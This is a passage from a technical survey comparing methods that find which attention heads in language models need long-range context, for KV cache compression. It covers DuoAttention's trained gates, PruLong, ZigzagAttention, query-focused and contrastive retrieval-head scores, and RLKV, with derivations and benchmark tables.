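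That overlap is more than chance would produce, since two random lists of ten from hundreds of heads would usually share none. But it is too small for a LOCOS score to replace a head's measured effect. Some disagreement is expected, because restoring one head does nothing if the answer also requires another. The disagreement could also come from the direct-path assumption. LOCOS ranked several heads in Gemma-3-12B's first layer highly but patching did not, and the researchers can't tell which explanation applies. They recommend treating the top LOCOS heads as collectively important.

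The LOCOS paper also suggests using the scores to compress the KV cache, keeping a full cache for high-scoring KV groups and compressing the rest, but doesn't test this. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36, and the paper warns that this approach could discard too much from the middle layers, where other methods find important heads. A high LOCOS score is a good reason to test a group before limiting it to nearby tokens, but a group with a low score may still need distant ones.

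## Learning a gate for each head

The most direct way to test whether a head depends on distant tokens is to block its access to them and measure how the model's output changes. Xiao and colleagues built DuoAttention on this idea, defining retrieval heads as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". By this definition, the previous-token head in the "archive code 7304" example is not a retrieval head, even if it is essential.

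Restricting one KV group at a time would take 256 runs per text in Llama-3-8B. DuoAttention instead learns a number for every group at once.

### Training the gates

Each KV group *g* gets a gate $\alpha_g$ between 0 and 1. The model computes the group's attention twice, once over all earlier tokens and once over only the sinks and the recent tokens, and mixes the results:

$$\text{output}_g = \alpha_g \cdot \text{full}_g + (1-\alpha_g)\cdot\text{streaming}_g$$

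A group with a gate of 1 works as usual, and one with a gate of 0 uses only streaming attention. All gates start at 1. The model's parameters stay fixed, so training adjusts only the gates. There are 256 in Llama-3-8B and 1,024 in Llama-2-7B, where every head has its own keys and values.

The training texts come from BookSum, a dataset of long narratives. The researchers insert ten random 32-word passkeys at random points, and the model has to recite all ten at the end. The texts range from 1,000 tokens to a maximum that depends on the model but never exceeds 32,000. During training, streaming attention keeps 128 sink tokens and 256 recent ones.

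The loss compares the final hidden states of the model with full attention and the model with mixed attention, at the positions *t* where the passkeys are recited:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\big(H^{(i)}_{\text{full}}[t]-H^{(i)}_{\text{mixed}}[t]\big)^2 + 0.05\sum_g |\alpha_g|$$

The first term is zero when every gate is 1, so on its own it would leave them there. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds 0.05 for each fully open gate. Training lowers a gate as long as this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the deviation.

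Training takes 2,000 steps with one text per step. The engineer then decides what share of the groups can keep a full cache and sets a cut-off to match. Gates above the cut-off become 1 and the rest become 0.

Xiao and colleagues also tried training with streaming attention that kept only the sinks or only the recent tokens, and both led to a worse choice of heads. This may be because dropping a sink can greatly change a head's output, so the head can appear to need distant tokens when it needs only the sink.

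### A single gate, worked out

Suppose only one gate can move, and let $d^2$ be the value of the loss's first term when that group has streaming attention only. With a gate of α, the group's output differs from its normal output by $(1-\alpha)$ times the full change. If later layers pass the change on in proportion, the deviation in the final hidden state shrinks by the same factor, and the loss is

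$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = d^2(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.05\,\alpha$$

Setting the derivative, $-2d^2(1-\alpha)+0.05$, to zero gives

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{0.025}{d^2}$$

When $d^2$ is below 0.025 this would be negative, so the gate stops at 0.

| Cost of full restriction ($d^2$) | Gate after training | Deviation left in training, $d^2(1-\alpha)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.00625 |
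| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.00025 |

A more important head always gets a gate at least as high as a less important one, so in this simple case the gates would rank heads in the same order as their deviations, apart from ties at 0. But the gates aren't proportional to importance, since the last two rows differ by a factor of ten in importance and by only 0.09 in their gates.

The gate also depends on the weight of the penalty. If the researchers had used a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the head with a cost of 0.25 would have ended with a gate of 0 instead of 0.9, even though its effect on the model would have been the same.

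The units of $d^2$ matter for the same reason, but they are unclear because Xiao and colleagues don't define the *N* that divides the loss. It looks like the number of texts, but in *ZIGZAGATTENTION*, a follow-up to DuoAttention, Liu, Zhang and Song (2025) write the formula with an average over the dimensions of the hidden state. Llama-3-8B's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so under that reading a gate would close completely unless the total squared change exceeded about 102, instead of 0.025. Anyone reimplementing the method needs to know which reading is correct before copying the weight of 0.05. Gate values from different models are hard to compare either way.

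### Heads trained together

In practice all the gates move at once, and the loss depends on their combined effect. Take two heads whose full restriction would change the final hidden state by the vectors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Under the same assumption of proportional effects, their loss is

$$\lVert(1-\alpha_1)\,\delta_1+(1-\alpha_2)\,\delta_2\rVert^2+0.05\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$$

If the two changes are at right angles, their squares simply add and each head gets the gate it would get alone.

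If the two heads' changes are equal and opposite, they cancel whenever the gates are equal, so both gates fall to 0, however large the changes are. With a $d^2$ of 1, the gate for either head alone would end at 0.975. Ablating one head at a time would rank both near the top, while DuoAttention ranks both at the bottom. DuoAttention's ranking is right for an engineer who restricts both heads, but a cut-off that falls among gates near 0 could restrict only one, and the full deviation would return.

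If the changes are identical, restricting one head makes restricting the other more harmful. Two heads that each have a $d^2$ of 0.05 would each get a gate of 0.5 if gated alone, but each gets 0.75 when they are gated together.

Joint training can also protect two heads that back each other up, which ablating one head at a time can miss. Closing both gates would add a lot of deviation, so training should leave at least one of them partly open. A gate therefore reflects how much deviation restricting its head adds, given the other gates' settings, weighed against a fixed penalty for keeping the gate open. It shouldn't be read as the head's individual effect.

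### Results with a quarter or half of the heads

Xiao and colleagues tested long-context versions of Llama-2-7B, with 25% of the heads keeping full attention, and Llama-3-8B, with 50% of the KV groups keeping it. Both models did well on the needle test at all depths, and Llama-3-8B did so in texts of up to 1,048,000 tokens. The gates had been trained on texts no longer than 32,000 tokens, so the choice of heads carried over to texts more than 30 times as long.

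The table gives average scores on all 21 LongBench tasks. The other methods had the same share of the cache as DuoAttention.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, 50% of cache | Llama-2-7B, 25% of cache |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention (whole cache) | 40.08 | 37.52 |
| DuoAttention | 40.21 | 34.49 |
| TOVA | 35.55 | 29.78 |
| H2O | 35.76 | 26.84 |
| Sinks and recent tokens for every head | 32.26 | 27.80 |

DuoAttention clearly beats the alternatives, but its average on Llama-3-8B nearly matches that of full attention partly because scores rose on two code-completion tasks, from 38.19 to 44.16 and from 38.94 to 46.12. Feng and colleagues saw a similar gain on code tasks. Without these two tasks, the average falls from 40.2 with full attention to 39.7 with DuoAttention, which is still a small loss. The largest drop was on a Chinese news-classification task, from 38.0 to 30.0.

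Llama-2-7B lost three points on average, although it had done well on the needle test with the same 25% of heads. Its score on a dialogue summarisation task fell from 42.1 to 33.1. So the needle test was too easy to show what the other 75% of heads contribute from distant text.

Later researchers also found little loss when half the heads kept full attention, but worse results when fewer did. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 39.78 for Llama-3-8B with full attention and 39.45 with DuoAttention at 50%. In *Cache Me If You Can*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) gave streaming attention to 70% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's score on recall tasks with inputs of around 128,000 tokens fell from 95.2 to 49.2.

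Short tasks can be used to test whether restricting the heads harms other abilities. In Llama-3-70B, DuoAttention with half the cache scored 47.09% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, compared with 47.85% for the full model. Giving every head only sinks and recent tokens, with the same total cache, lowered the score to 5.57%. This is good evidence for the gates, because writing short programs has little in common with reciting passkeys.

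The memory saving depends on the share of groups that keep every token. At a million tokens, half of Llama-3-8B's groups would need 69 of the original 137 GB, and the other half, with 320 tokens each, would need only about 0.02 GB. The measured saving is smaller because the model's weights also take up memory. Xiao and colleagues report that total memory fell by a factor of up to 2.55 in Llama-2-7B and 1.67 in Llama-3-8B, compared with limits of 4 and 2 for very long texts. Generating each new token was also up to 2.18 and 1.50 times faster, respectively.

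### The comparison with attention profiling

To compare gates with attention profiling, the researchers used both methods to select heads in Mistral-7B from the same synthetic passkey data. They tested each selection on a new passkey task and on MMLU. In the new passkey task, the model had to reproduce exactly an eight-word passkey placed at each of 100 depths in 30,000 words of text. They report that the gates did significantly better and that profiling did poorly at identifying the retrieval heads. They plot the results but give no accuracies in the text.

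The test uses the same data for both methods, so better examples can't explain the result. It also makes the change that an engineer would make. But it covers one model and one kind of retrieval, and the MMLU half is probably not very sensitive. In Llama-3-70B, even limiting every head to sinks and recent tokens, with half the cache, lowered MMLU accuracy only from 79.38% to 77.46%.

It's also unclear how well the result applies to profiling in general. The paper describes its comparison method as profiling "as used in" FastGen and RazorAttention, but those two methods compute quite different scores. Even two needle-based scores selected different heads in Bayram's tests, so another attention score might do better than one that performed poorly.

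DuoAttention scored much higher than FastGen in a separate comparison. On 16 LongBench tasks, Llama-3-8B averaged 40.01 with DuoAttention and 32.82 with FastGen, which kept slightly more of the cache. On five tasks, Llama-2-7B averaged 32.81 with DuoAttention and 19.01 with FastGen. However, FastGen also chooses which kinds of token each head keeps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of heads. To reach these cache sizes, Xiao and colleagues had to let FastGen lose up to 13% of each head's attention in one model and 30% in the other. In tests by FastGen's developers, a 7% loss had already reduced quality.

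Xiao and colleagues attribute the advantage to three things that attention scores leave out: the effect on the final output, the value vectors, and how attention varies between layers and heads. Attention scores do omit all three, but the Mistral experiment can't show which omission leads profiling to choose the wrong heads, because the gates differ from profiling in all three respects and are also trained jointly.

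The formula for dropping tokens supports the point about value vectors, but the evidence that they matter in practice is mixed. In Gema and colleagues' attention-only control, including the values helped on three of six models and hurt on one. That test removed heads' ability to search instead of restricting them to nearby tokens, so its result may not apply here.

To test whether it matters that the gates are trained on the final output, a researcher could rank KV groups by the exact change in their own outputs and compare that ranking with the gates. Both would account for the value vectors, but only the gates would account for later layers. The objection that attention distributions vary is the easiest to test. Since a share of 0.2 may be high in one layer and ordinary in another, rescaling the attention scores within each layer before ranking the heads should remove some of the problem.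 DuoAttention's experiments include neither test.

A more recent method makes the passkey evidence look less decisive. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, classify heads from the model's weights alone, without running it on any text. The match score between two tokens depends on the product of a head's key and query matrices, $W_K^{\top}W_Q$. This matrix has up to 128 singular values in a typical head, each measuring how strongly the head matches tokens along one direction. Dividing them by their sum gives shares $p_k$, from which the researchers calculate the effective rank:

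$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank is 128 if all directions are equally strong and 1 if a single direction has all the strength. Yang and colleagues treat heads with a low effective rank as retrieval heads because they reason that a few dominant directions let a head search for specific content. To score a KV group, they average the scores of the heads that share its cache.

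They tested the ranking on Llama-3.1-8B by having it retrieve passkeys from texts of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy barely changed when they switched the heads with the highest effective rank to streaming attention first. It collapsed when they started with the lowest, and switching heads in random order gave accuracy in between. With half the heads limited to streaming attention, the tested models kept 96.5% of their full-attention performance on average.

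This score ignores value vectors and the model's final output, yet it separates the heads that a passkey test depends on from those it doesn't. Success on passkey tests is therefore weak evidence that a method has to include value vectors and the final output. DuoAttention's results are persuasive evidence for the narrower claim that trained gates find heads an engineer can safely restrict.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, also support the gates, using models that combine ordinary attention with recurrent layers, which compress the past into a fixed-size state. They suspected that recurrent layers learn retrieval early in training, leaving little training pressure for attention to learn it. To test this, they trained one 510-million-parameter model normally and another with its recurrent layers frozen at the start. They then trained DuoAttention-style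 gates on both for 1,000 steps and masked the attention heads in order of gate value, lowest first.

Retrieval accuracy in the normally trained model fell sharply only when they masked the last head. In the other model, it stayed largely unchanged until they reached the last three. The gates had ranked the heads that mattered most for retrieval highest, even though training had measured the effect of partly restricting heads and the test masked them outright. The experiment doesn't compare the gates with an attention score, which might have found the same few heads.

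A benchmark baseline called "DuoAttention" doesn't always use trained gates. *LKV* (2026), which presents a method for dividing the cache between heads, uses the official DuoAttention results for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B had no official results, so the baseline for that model classifies heads by their measured attention on synthetic inputs. This is a form of attention profiling, so its scores aren't evidence of how well trained gates work.

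### From fractional gates to binary ones

During training a gate can have a value such as 0.6, but in use it is rounded, so a group has either a full cache or a short one. Bhaskar and colleagues object that the training ignores this rounding. Their method, PruLong, learns binary choices instead.

The one-gate example shows how large the effect can be. Rounding a gate up to 1 removes the head's deviation. Rounding it down to 0 raises the squared deviation from $d^2(1-\alpha)^2$ to $d^2$, which multiplies it by

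$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

This factor is 16 for a gate of 0.75 and 100 for a gate of 0.9, so fractional gates can make a set of heads look much safer to restrict than it is.

With a single head, a cut-off of 0.5 would solve the problem. Keeping the head adds a penalty of 0.05 to the loss and restricting it adds $d^2$, so the head is worth keeping if $d^2$ is above 0.05, which is exactly when the gate is above 0.5. But DuoAttention sets its cut-off by the share of groups the engineer wants to keep. If 40% of the gates end above 0.5 and there is memory for only 25% of the groups, some groups with gates above 0.5 will lose their distant tokens.

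Later layers may widen the gap further. A head with a gate of 0.5 passes on half the signal it takes from the passkey, which may be enough for a later head to pick out the right token. Halving the signal would then do little damage during training, although the later head might fail if the signal disappeared completely.

Evidence on the size of the gap in practice is mixed. The drop in recall to 49.2 at 70% streaming heads is consistent with a large gap. PruLong kept 91.4 with the same share, but it also changed the loss and the training data. *KV Admission* (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on gates that decide which tokens enter the cache, training one version with continuous gates and another with nearly binary ones. The two performed almost identically at the paper's usual cache sizes, and the binary version was modestly better only when the cache was very small.

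That result may understate the problem for DuoAttention. The loss in *KV Admission* includes a term that pushes gates towards 0 or 1, while DuoAttention's L1 penalty pushes gates down equally at every value and can leave them anywhere in between. *KV Admission* also gates tokens instead of heads, so a wrong decision loses one token, while in DuoAttention it loses everything a KV group could have read from the distant text.

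As a compromise, training can move gradually from continuous gates to binary ones. *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026), which also uses a gate for each token, starts training with continuous gates and blends them into binary ones over the last 500 steps. The early steps keep the smooth gradients that make continuous gates easy to train, and the model adjusts to the rounding before training ends.

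### One kind of attention per layer

DuoAttention usually leaves both retrieval heads and streaming heads in the same layer. The software then has to compute attention separately for each kind, and the extra indexing and memory access take time. ZigzagAttention, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this by requiring all heads in a layer to be the same kind.

Liu and colleagues' method starts from DuoAttention's trained gates and the resulting classification of each head as retrieval or streaming. Turning a retrieval head into a streaming head adds a penalty equal to its gate value, α. Turning a streaming head into a retrieval head subtracts a smaller amount, ωα, where ω is between 0 and 1. For a given number of streaming layers, the method searches for the combination of layers with the lowest total penalty. A 32-layer model with half its layers streaming has about 601 million combinations,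 and they report that the search takes about seven minutes.

The search turns out to be unnecessary. Let $S_l$ be the sum of the gates of layer *l*'s retrieval heads and $G_l$ the sum for its streaming heads. Making the layer streaming costs $S_l$ and also forgoes a credit of $\omega G_l$. The total is lowest when the streaming layers are those with the smallest values of

$$S_l+\omega\,G_l$$

Sorting 32 numbers gives the same answer at once.

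A more serious weakness is that the method adds up gates as if each were proportional to the squared deviation that restricting its head would cause. In the one-gate example, a gate of 0.9 corresponds to a $d^2$ of 0.25 and a gate of 0.999 to a $d^2$ of 25. Two heads at 0.9 would count for more than one head at 0.999, although restricting the one head would cause 50 times as much squared deviation as restricting the two, if their effects simply add. A layer with a single indispensable head could therefore become a streaming layer. Converting each gate back into an estimate of $d^2$, $0.025/(1-\alpha)$, before adding would avoid some of this, although gates very close to 1 would give unstable estimates.

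With half the layers of Llama-3-8B streaming, ZigzagAttention averaged 38.44 on LongBench, about one point below DuoAttention, and decoding was up to 37% faster. The speed advantage shrank as outputs became longer. The model passed needle tests at lengths from 40,000 to 280,000 tokens, but it did worse than DuoAttention on questions that require combining several documents. It scored 38.53 on HotpotQA, compared with 43.28 for DuoAttention, and 23.61 on 2WikiMQA, compared with 29.90. Higher scores on code completion partly offset these losses in the average.

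Liu and colleagues also trained one gate per layer after choosing the layers, and the model then handled needle tests of up to 600,000 tokens. Gates trained for individual heads were evidently imperfect predictors of what whole layers could do without.

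## Finding heads with synthetic prompts, natural text or generated reasoning

Every score described so far depends on the text that the researcher gives the model. DuoAttention sets its gates using random passkeys, but people use language models for work such as contracts, code and long calculations. Passkeys are a convenient choice if the same heads matter for that work. If not, a compressed model could pass every passkey test after losing heads that its users depend on.

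### The argument for passkeys

Xiao and colleagues chose passkeys because few tokens in natural text depend on distant text. Suppose that restricting a head raises the next-token loss by 2 on tokens that depend on distant text and has no effect on others. If one token in 1,000 depends on distant text, the average loss rises by only 0.002. In a passkey prompt where only the recited tokens count, it rises by 2. A penalty of 0.05 for keeping the head's gate open would therefore close the gate on the natural text but leave it open on the passkey prompt.

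The Mistral-7B experiment that tested attention profiling also compared gates trained on passkeys with gates trained by language modelling, which computed the loss on every token of natural text. The passkey-trained gates did significantly better. The result is hard to interpret because the two versions differed in both the text and the loss. The passkey half of the test also favours gates trained to preserve passkey retrieval.

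### Binary gates from books and code

Bhaskar and colleagues had much better results with natural text. They trained PruLong's binary gates to minimise the ordinary next-token loss on long documents such as books and code repositories, mixed with shorter texts.

Binary gates are difficult to train because gradient descent needs small changes, and a gate that can only be 0 or 1 has none. PruLong treats each gate as a weighted coin toss and learns the weighting, using an approximation called the hard-concrete distribution. Each head has a learned number $\theta$. At every training step the method draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

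$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head with $\theta$ = 2 gets an *s* above one half in 88% of draws, and one with $\theta$ = 0 does so in 50%. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the values of *s* come to 0 and 1.

The method then stretches *s* to a slightly wider range and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With a range from −0.1 to 1.1, for example, an *s* of 0.05 becomes −0.04, which is clipped to 0, and an *s* of 0.95 becomes 1.04, which is clipped to 1. The model therefore often runs with heads fully on or fully off during training. Between 0 and 1, the gate changes smoothly with $\theta$, so gradient descent can adjust $\theta$.

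PruLong also replaces DuoAttention's fixed penalty with a target. If *S* is the expected share of streaming heads and *T* is the target share, the training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{\le n}) + \lambda_1 (S-T) + \lambda_2 (S-T)^2$$

Training adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to make the penalty as large as possible and the gates to make the total as small as possible. This is stable only when *S* reaches *T*. *T* rises from zero over the first 800 of 1,000 steps. After training, the engineer gives full attention to the heads with the highest $\theta$.

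Because the penalty adapts to the size of the loss, a sparse signal that raises the average loss by only 0.002 can be enough to keep a head if restricting other heads raises it less. The rise still has to stand out from random variation, which is easier with more tokens. PruLong uses about a million tokens per step and a billion in all, compared with at most 64 million in DuoAttention's original recipe.

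### Data and loss together

Bhaskar and colleagues trained both methods on both kinds of data, then switched 70% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B to streaming attention. In the recall tasks, the model has to retrieve numbers, keys or identifiers hidden in roughly 100,000 tokens of text.

| Method and training data | Recall | Questions on retrieved documents | Classification from many examples | Turning web pages into tables | Travel planning |
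|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 95.2 | 59.5 | 83.9 | 32.9 | 55.0 |
| DuoAttention, passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| DuoAttention, natural text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 77.4 | 17.0 | 43.0 |
| PruLong, passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 16.9 | 23.0 |
| PruLong, natural text | 91.4 | 61.1 | 81.6 | 30.2 | 38.0 |

Switching from passkeys to natural text lowered recall by 10.6 points with DuoAttention and raised it by 26.2 with PruLong. Training DuoAttention four times as long on natural text raised recall only slightly, to 39.3. Which data is better therefore depends on the loss, so an engineer has to choose the two together.

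This is probably because DuoAttention's loss counts every change in the final hidden state, while next-token loss counts only changes that affect the prediction. The difference matters little with passkeys, because DuoAttention's loss then covers only the positions where the model is retrieving something. On natural text, a head's gate can stay open because the head changes the hidden state at thousands of ordinary tokens that the model would have predicted correctly anyway.

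The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because PruLong also differs from DuoAttention in using binary gates and a target share of streaming heads. The target clearly contributes, since with 70% of heads streaming, gates trained for a 70% target did better than those trained for other targets, although the others also beat DuoAttention. Training DuoAttention's fractional gates with next-token loss would show how much the loss matters by itself.

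Although natural text made DuoAttention worse at some tasks, its travel-planning score almost doubled, from 22.0 to 43.0, and was higher than PruLong's. Some realistic data is also unsuitable for PruLong. When Bhaskar and colleagues tried Context Synthesis, a dataset that works well for teaching models to follow instructions over long texts, recall fell to 21.6, far below the result with passkeys, and the score for turning web pages into tables fell to 3.4.

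The table exaggerates the practical difference between the methods, because nobody would deploy a model that had lost half its recall. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also estimated how much cache each method needs to keep 90% of the full model's performance. They measured cache use by how many entries stay in memory and for how long, relative to full attention. For recall, DuoAttention needed 58% and PruLong 46%. PruLong also needed less on every other group of tasks except travel planning, where it needed 93% and DuoAttention 91%.

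### Fine-tuning on synthetic and real data

Unlike DuoAttention and PruLong, which leave the model's weights unchanged, *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) fine-tuned the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B so that the models could handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. It used either real examples of a task or synthetic imitations, then compared the retrieval heads in the resulting models.

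The three tasks were MDQA, where one of many paragraphs answers the question; MuSiQue, where each question requires three facts from different paragraphs; and a citation task, where the model has to say which two of ten documents support a statement. The synthetic versions replaced names with four-character codes, replaced the surrounding paragraphs with repeated filler sentences, or did both. The most artificial versions contained only lists and dictionaries of codes, with no natural language.

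Fine-tuning on real data worked best for Llama on all three tasks. On MDQA, the F1 score was 0.83 with real data and 0.49 with the best synthetic data. The difference was much smaller on MuSiQue (0.45 and 0.41) and the citation task (0.81 and 0.79). Realism did not reliably predict which synthetic data would work. On MDQA, the version with real names and varied text made Llama perform worse than it had without fine-tuning, while replacing the names with codes gave the best synthetic result.

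Zhao and colleagues counted a head as a retrieval head if it scored above zero on Wu and colleagues' copy score. On MuSiQue, training on real data produced 129 retrieval heads in Llama. The best synthetic imitation produced 112, of which 76% were also among the 129. A weaker imitation, with codes and filler, produced 74, of which 82% were among the 129. The weaker synthetic data thus mostly trained a subset of the heads that real data trained. Each model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on, so the differences reflect the test prompts as well as the training.

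They next tested whether a training set that covers more of the real task's heads also gives a better model. On Llama, the rank correlation between coverage and F1 was 0.22 for MDQA, 0.75 for MuSiQue and 1.00 for the citation task. On Mistral, it was 0.16, 0.40 and 0.82.

These correlations look inflated because the Llama figures include the model trained on the full real dataset, which covers its own heads perfectly and has the highest score. Without it, the correlation falls to −0.12 for MDQA and about 0.6 for MuSiQue. It stays at 1.00 for the citation task, but with only five training sets left. Coverage therefore predicts performance on two of the tasks but not on MDQA. Zhao and colleagues report a strong relationship when they also account for the size of each head's score.

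Even with real data, the heads found depend on the task. Zhao and colleagues compared the full lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no heads in common. In Llama, the similarity between MDQA and MuSiQue was 0.84. The similarity between MDQA and the citation task was 0.44 for heads that attend to the document number the model has to output, and 0.15 for heads that attend to the supporting text.

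Zhao and colleagues conclude that having the right retrieval heads is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Part of their evidence that it is necessary is that masking the highest-scoring heads consistently reduced performance more than masking random ones. To show that it isn't sufficient, they copied the outputs of selected heads, at every token of the prompt, from the model trained on real data into a model trained on synthetic data.

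The clearest case was the Llama model that had learned MDQA from dictionaries of codes. Its F1 score was 0.48. Copying in heads from the better model that both models used for retrieval raised the score to 0.73. Copying the same number of heads that only the better model used gave 0.43, and copying random heads gave 0.50. The weaker model already had the right heads, but their outputs were less useful. One explanation is that synthetic training also changes earlier layers, so the retrieval heads receive inputs that suit codes better than real text.

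Shared heads gave the best result in 11 of the 17 comparisons on Llama and tied for best in another. On one synthetic version of MuSiQue, however, copying them lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.19.

This problem is less serious for an engineer who only restricts the cache. The heads' weights don't change, so synthetic prompts can lead the engineer to choose the wrong heads but can't degrade the heads themselves.

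### Heads found with natural questions

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* tests more directly whether needle heads matter for natural questions, because it compares heads within one unchanged model. It scores heads by their attention from the question to the evidence, using 70 questions about long chat histories.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 query-focused heads, which were found with natural questions, were also in the top 32 by copy score on needle tests. The top-64 lists shared 32 heads. Removing the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing the top 32 needle heads did much less damage. The heads found with natural questions were therefore more important for the synthetic test than the heads found with the synthetic test.

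The query-focused method changes both the score and the data, so the researchers also applied the new score to needle tests. They used the attention of the 16 top-ranked heads to find relevant passages in chat histories. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages they found.

| Score and data used to choose heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy score, needle tests | 81.5 | 70.7 |
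| Query-focused score, needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused score, general-knowledge questions | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| Query-focused score, questions about chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Changing the score helped much more than changing the data on Qwen, and about as much on Llama. Most of the gain from changing the data came from using the same kind of material as the test. General-knowledge questions did only half a point better than needle tests. A team with only needle tests can therefore get much of the benefit by no longer requiring a head to copy words exactly.

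A head can attend strongly to the right passage and even more strongly to a wrong one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, designed a score that penalises this. If $a^+$ is a head's attention to the right passage and $a_i$ its attention to wrong passage *i*, the score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\exp(a^+/t)}{\exp(a^+/t) + \sum_i \exp(a_i/t)}$$

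The temperature *t* sets how sharply the contrastive score changes with differences in attention. Suppose one head gives 0.3 of its attention to the right passage and 0.5 to a wrong one, while another gives 0.2 and 0.01. The query-focused score ranks the first head higher. With *t* at 0.1, the contrastive score is 0.12 for the first head and 0.87 for the second.

Tran and colleagues used 1,000 general-knowledge questions, each with one correct passage and 49 wrong ones that a search system had rated as similar to the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top eight contrastive heads was among the top eight needle heads, and three were among the top eight query-focused heads. In Mistral-7B, two were in each of the other top eights. The lists overlapped more when extended to the top 32 heads in Llama, where the contrastive list shared 16 heads with the needle list and 27 with the query-focused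 list.

Those last two figures imply that at least 11 heads were on both the needle and query-focused lists, compared with the eight that the query-focused paper found in the same model. The score had not changed, so the difference probably comes from the data used to compute it.

The topic of the questions mattered much less. When Tran and colleagues replaced the general-knowledge questions with questions about biomedicine, scientific claims, finance or fact-checking, at least six of the top eight heads stayed the same each time. The average quality of search rankings based on the new top eight changed by at most 0.3 points out of 100.

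The heads' locations suggest why needle tests and natural questions identify different heads. Llama's top eight contrastive heads are in layers 8 to 14, while five of its top eight needle heads are in layers 16 to 27. Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in the citation task, with heads that attend to the supporting text concentrated in the middle layers. Perhaps the middle-layer heads find the relevant passage and later heads copy the answer from it. A model needs both steps to answer in words, but a score based on the question's attention mainly detects the first and a copy score mainly detects the second.

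Tran and colleagues' test covers only the first step. They use the heads' attention to rank search results, so the model never writes an answer. On 15 search tasks, Llama's average score was 52.1 with contrastive heads, 51.3 with query-focused heads and 50.0 with needle heads. The largest gain over query-focused heads was in finding duplicate questions, where wrong answers closely resemble right ones. This gain fits the purpose of the score, but the test doesn't show which heads need a full cache when the model generates text.

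### Heads found with generated reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long chain of steps before answering, so much of what it later needs to look up is text it wrote itself. Passkeys don't test this kind of lookup, and PruLong's natural text doesn't fully test it either. PruLong's training always supplies the correct preceding words, so the model never has to continue from a small mistake caused by restricting a head.

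Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, trained gates on the model's own solutions to mathematical problems. Their method, RLKV, keeps DuoAttention's gates and L1 penalty but replaces the comparison of hidden states with reinforcement learning. The model writes four solutions to each problem with its gates partly closed, and each solution earns a reward $r_i$ that depends on whether the final answer is correct. The method then compares each solution with the others:

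$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If three solutions earn 1 and the fourth earns 0, the correct ones each get an *A* of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training adjusts the gates to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong one less likely.

This arrangement can collapse. If all four solutions are wrong, none is better than the others, so the reward no longer indicates which gates to open. The penalty keeps closing them, and the model gets worse still. Du and colleagues prevented this in two ways. They used 3,000 problems that the model could already solve with a full cache, and they made the weight of the penalty depend on the average reward $\bar r$:

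$$\beta' = \begin{cases}\beta\,(e^{\bar r}-1) & \text{if } \bar r > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty applies only when at least three of the four solutions are correct. One of the three models used a slightly higher threshold, 0.55, which gives the same rule.

The training solutions were at most about 8,000 tokens long. To see whether the chosen heads work on longer inputs, Du and colleagues used LongReason, a set of reasoning questions with about 64,000 tokens of text. They tested reasoning versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and gave DuoAttention's streaming heads the same short cache as RLKV's. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

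| Share of KV groups restricted | Llama, DuoAttention | Llama, RLKV | Qwen, DuoAttention | Qwen, RLKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.25 | 49.25 | 70.25 | 70.25 |
| 20% | 49.5 | 50.5 | 69.75 | 68.5 |
| 40% | 48.75 | 52.5 | 63.25 | 68.25 |
| 60% | 35.25 | 45.25 | 55.5 | 58.25 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With 400 questions, the ten-point advantage on Llama at 60% is probably not due to chance, but the 2.75-point advantage on Qwen could easily be. Both methods were adequate at 20%, and neither was usable at 80%. On shorter tasks at 60%, Llama scored nine points higher with RLKV on 500 mathematical problems (78.0 against 69.0) and 11.4 points higher on the programming problems of MBPP (51.8 against 40.4). The programming result is encouraging because the gates had been trained only on mathematics.

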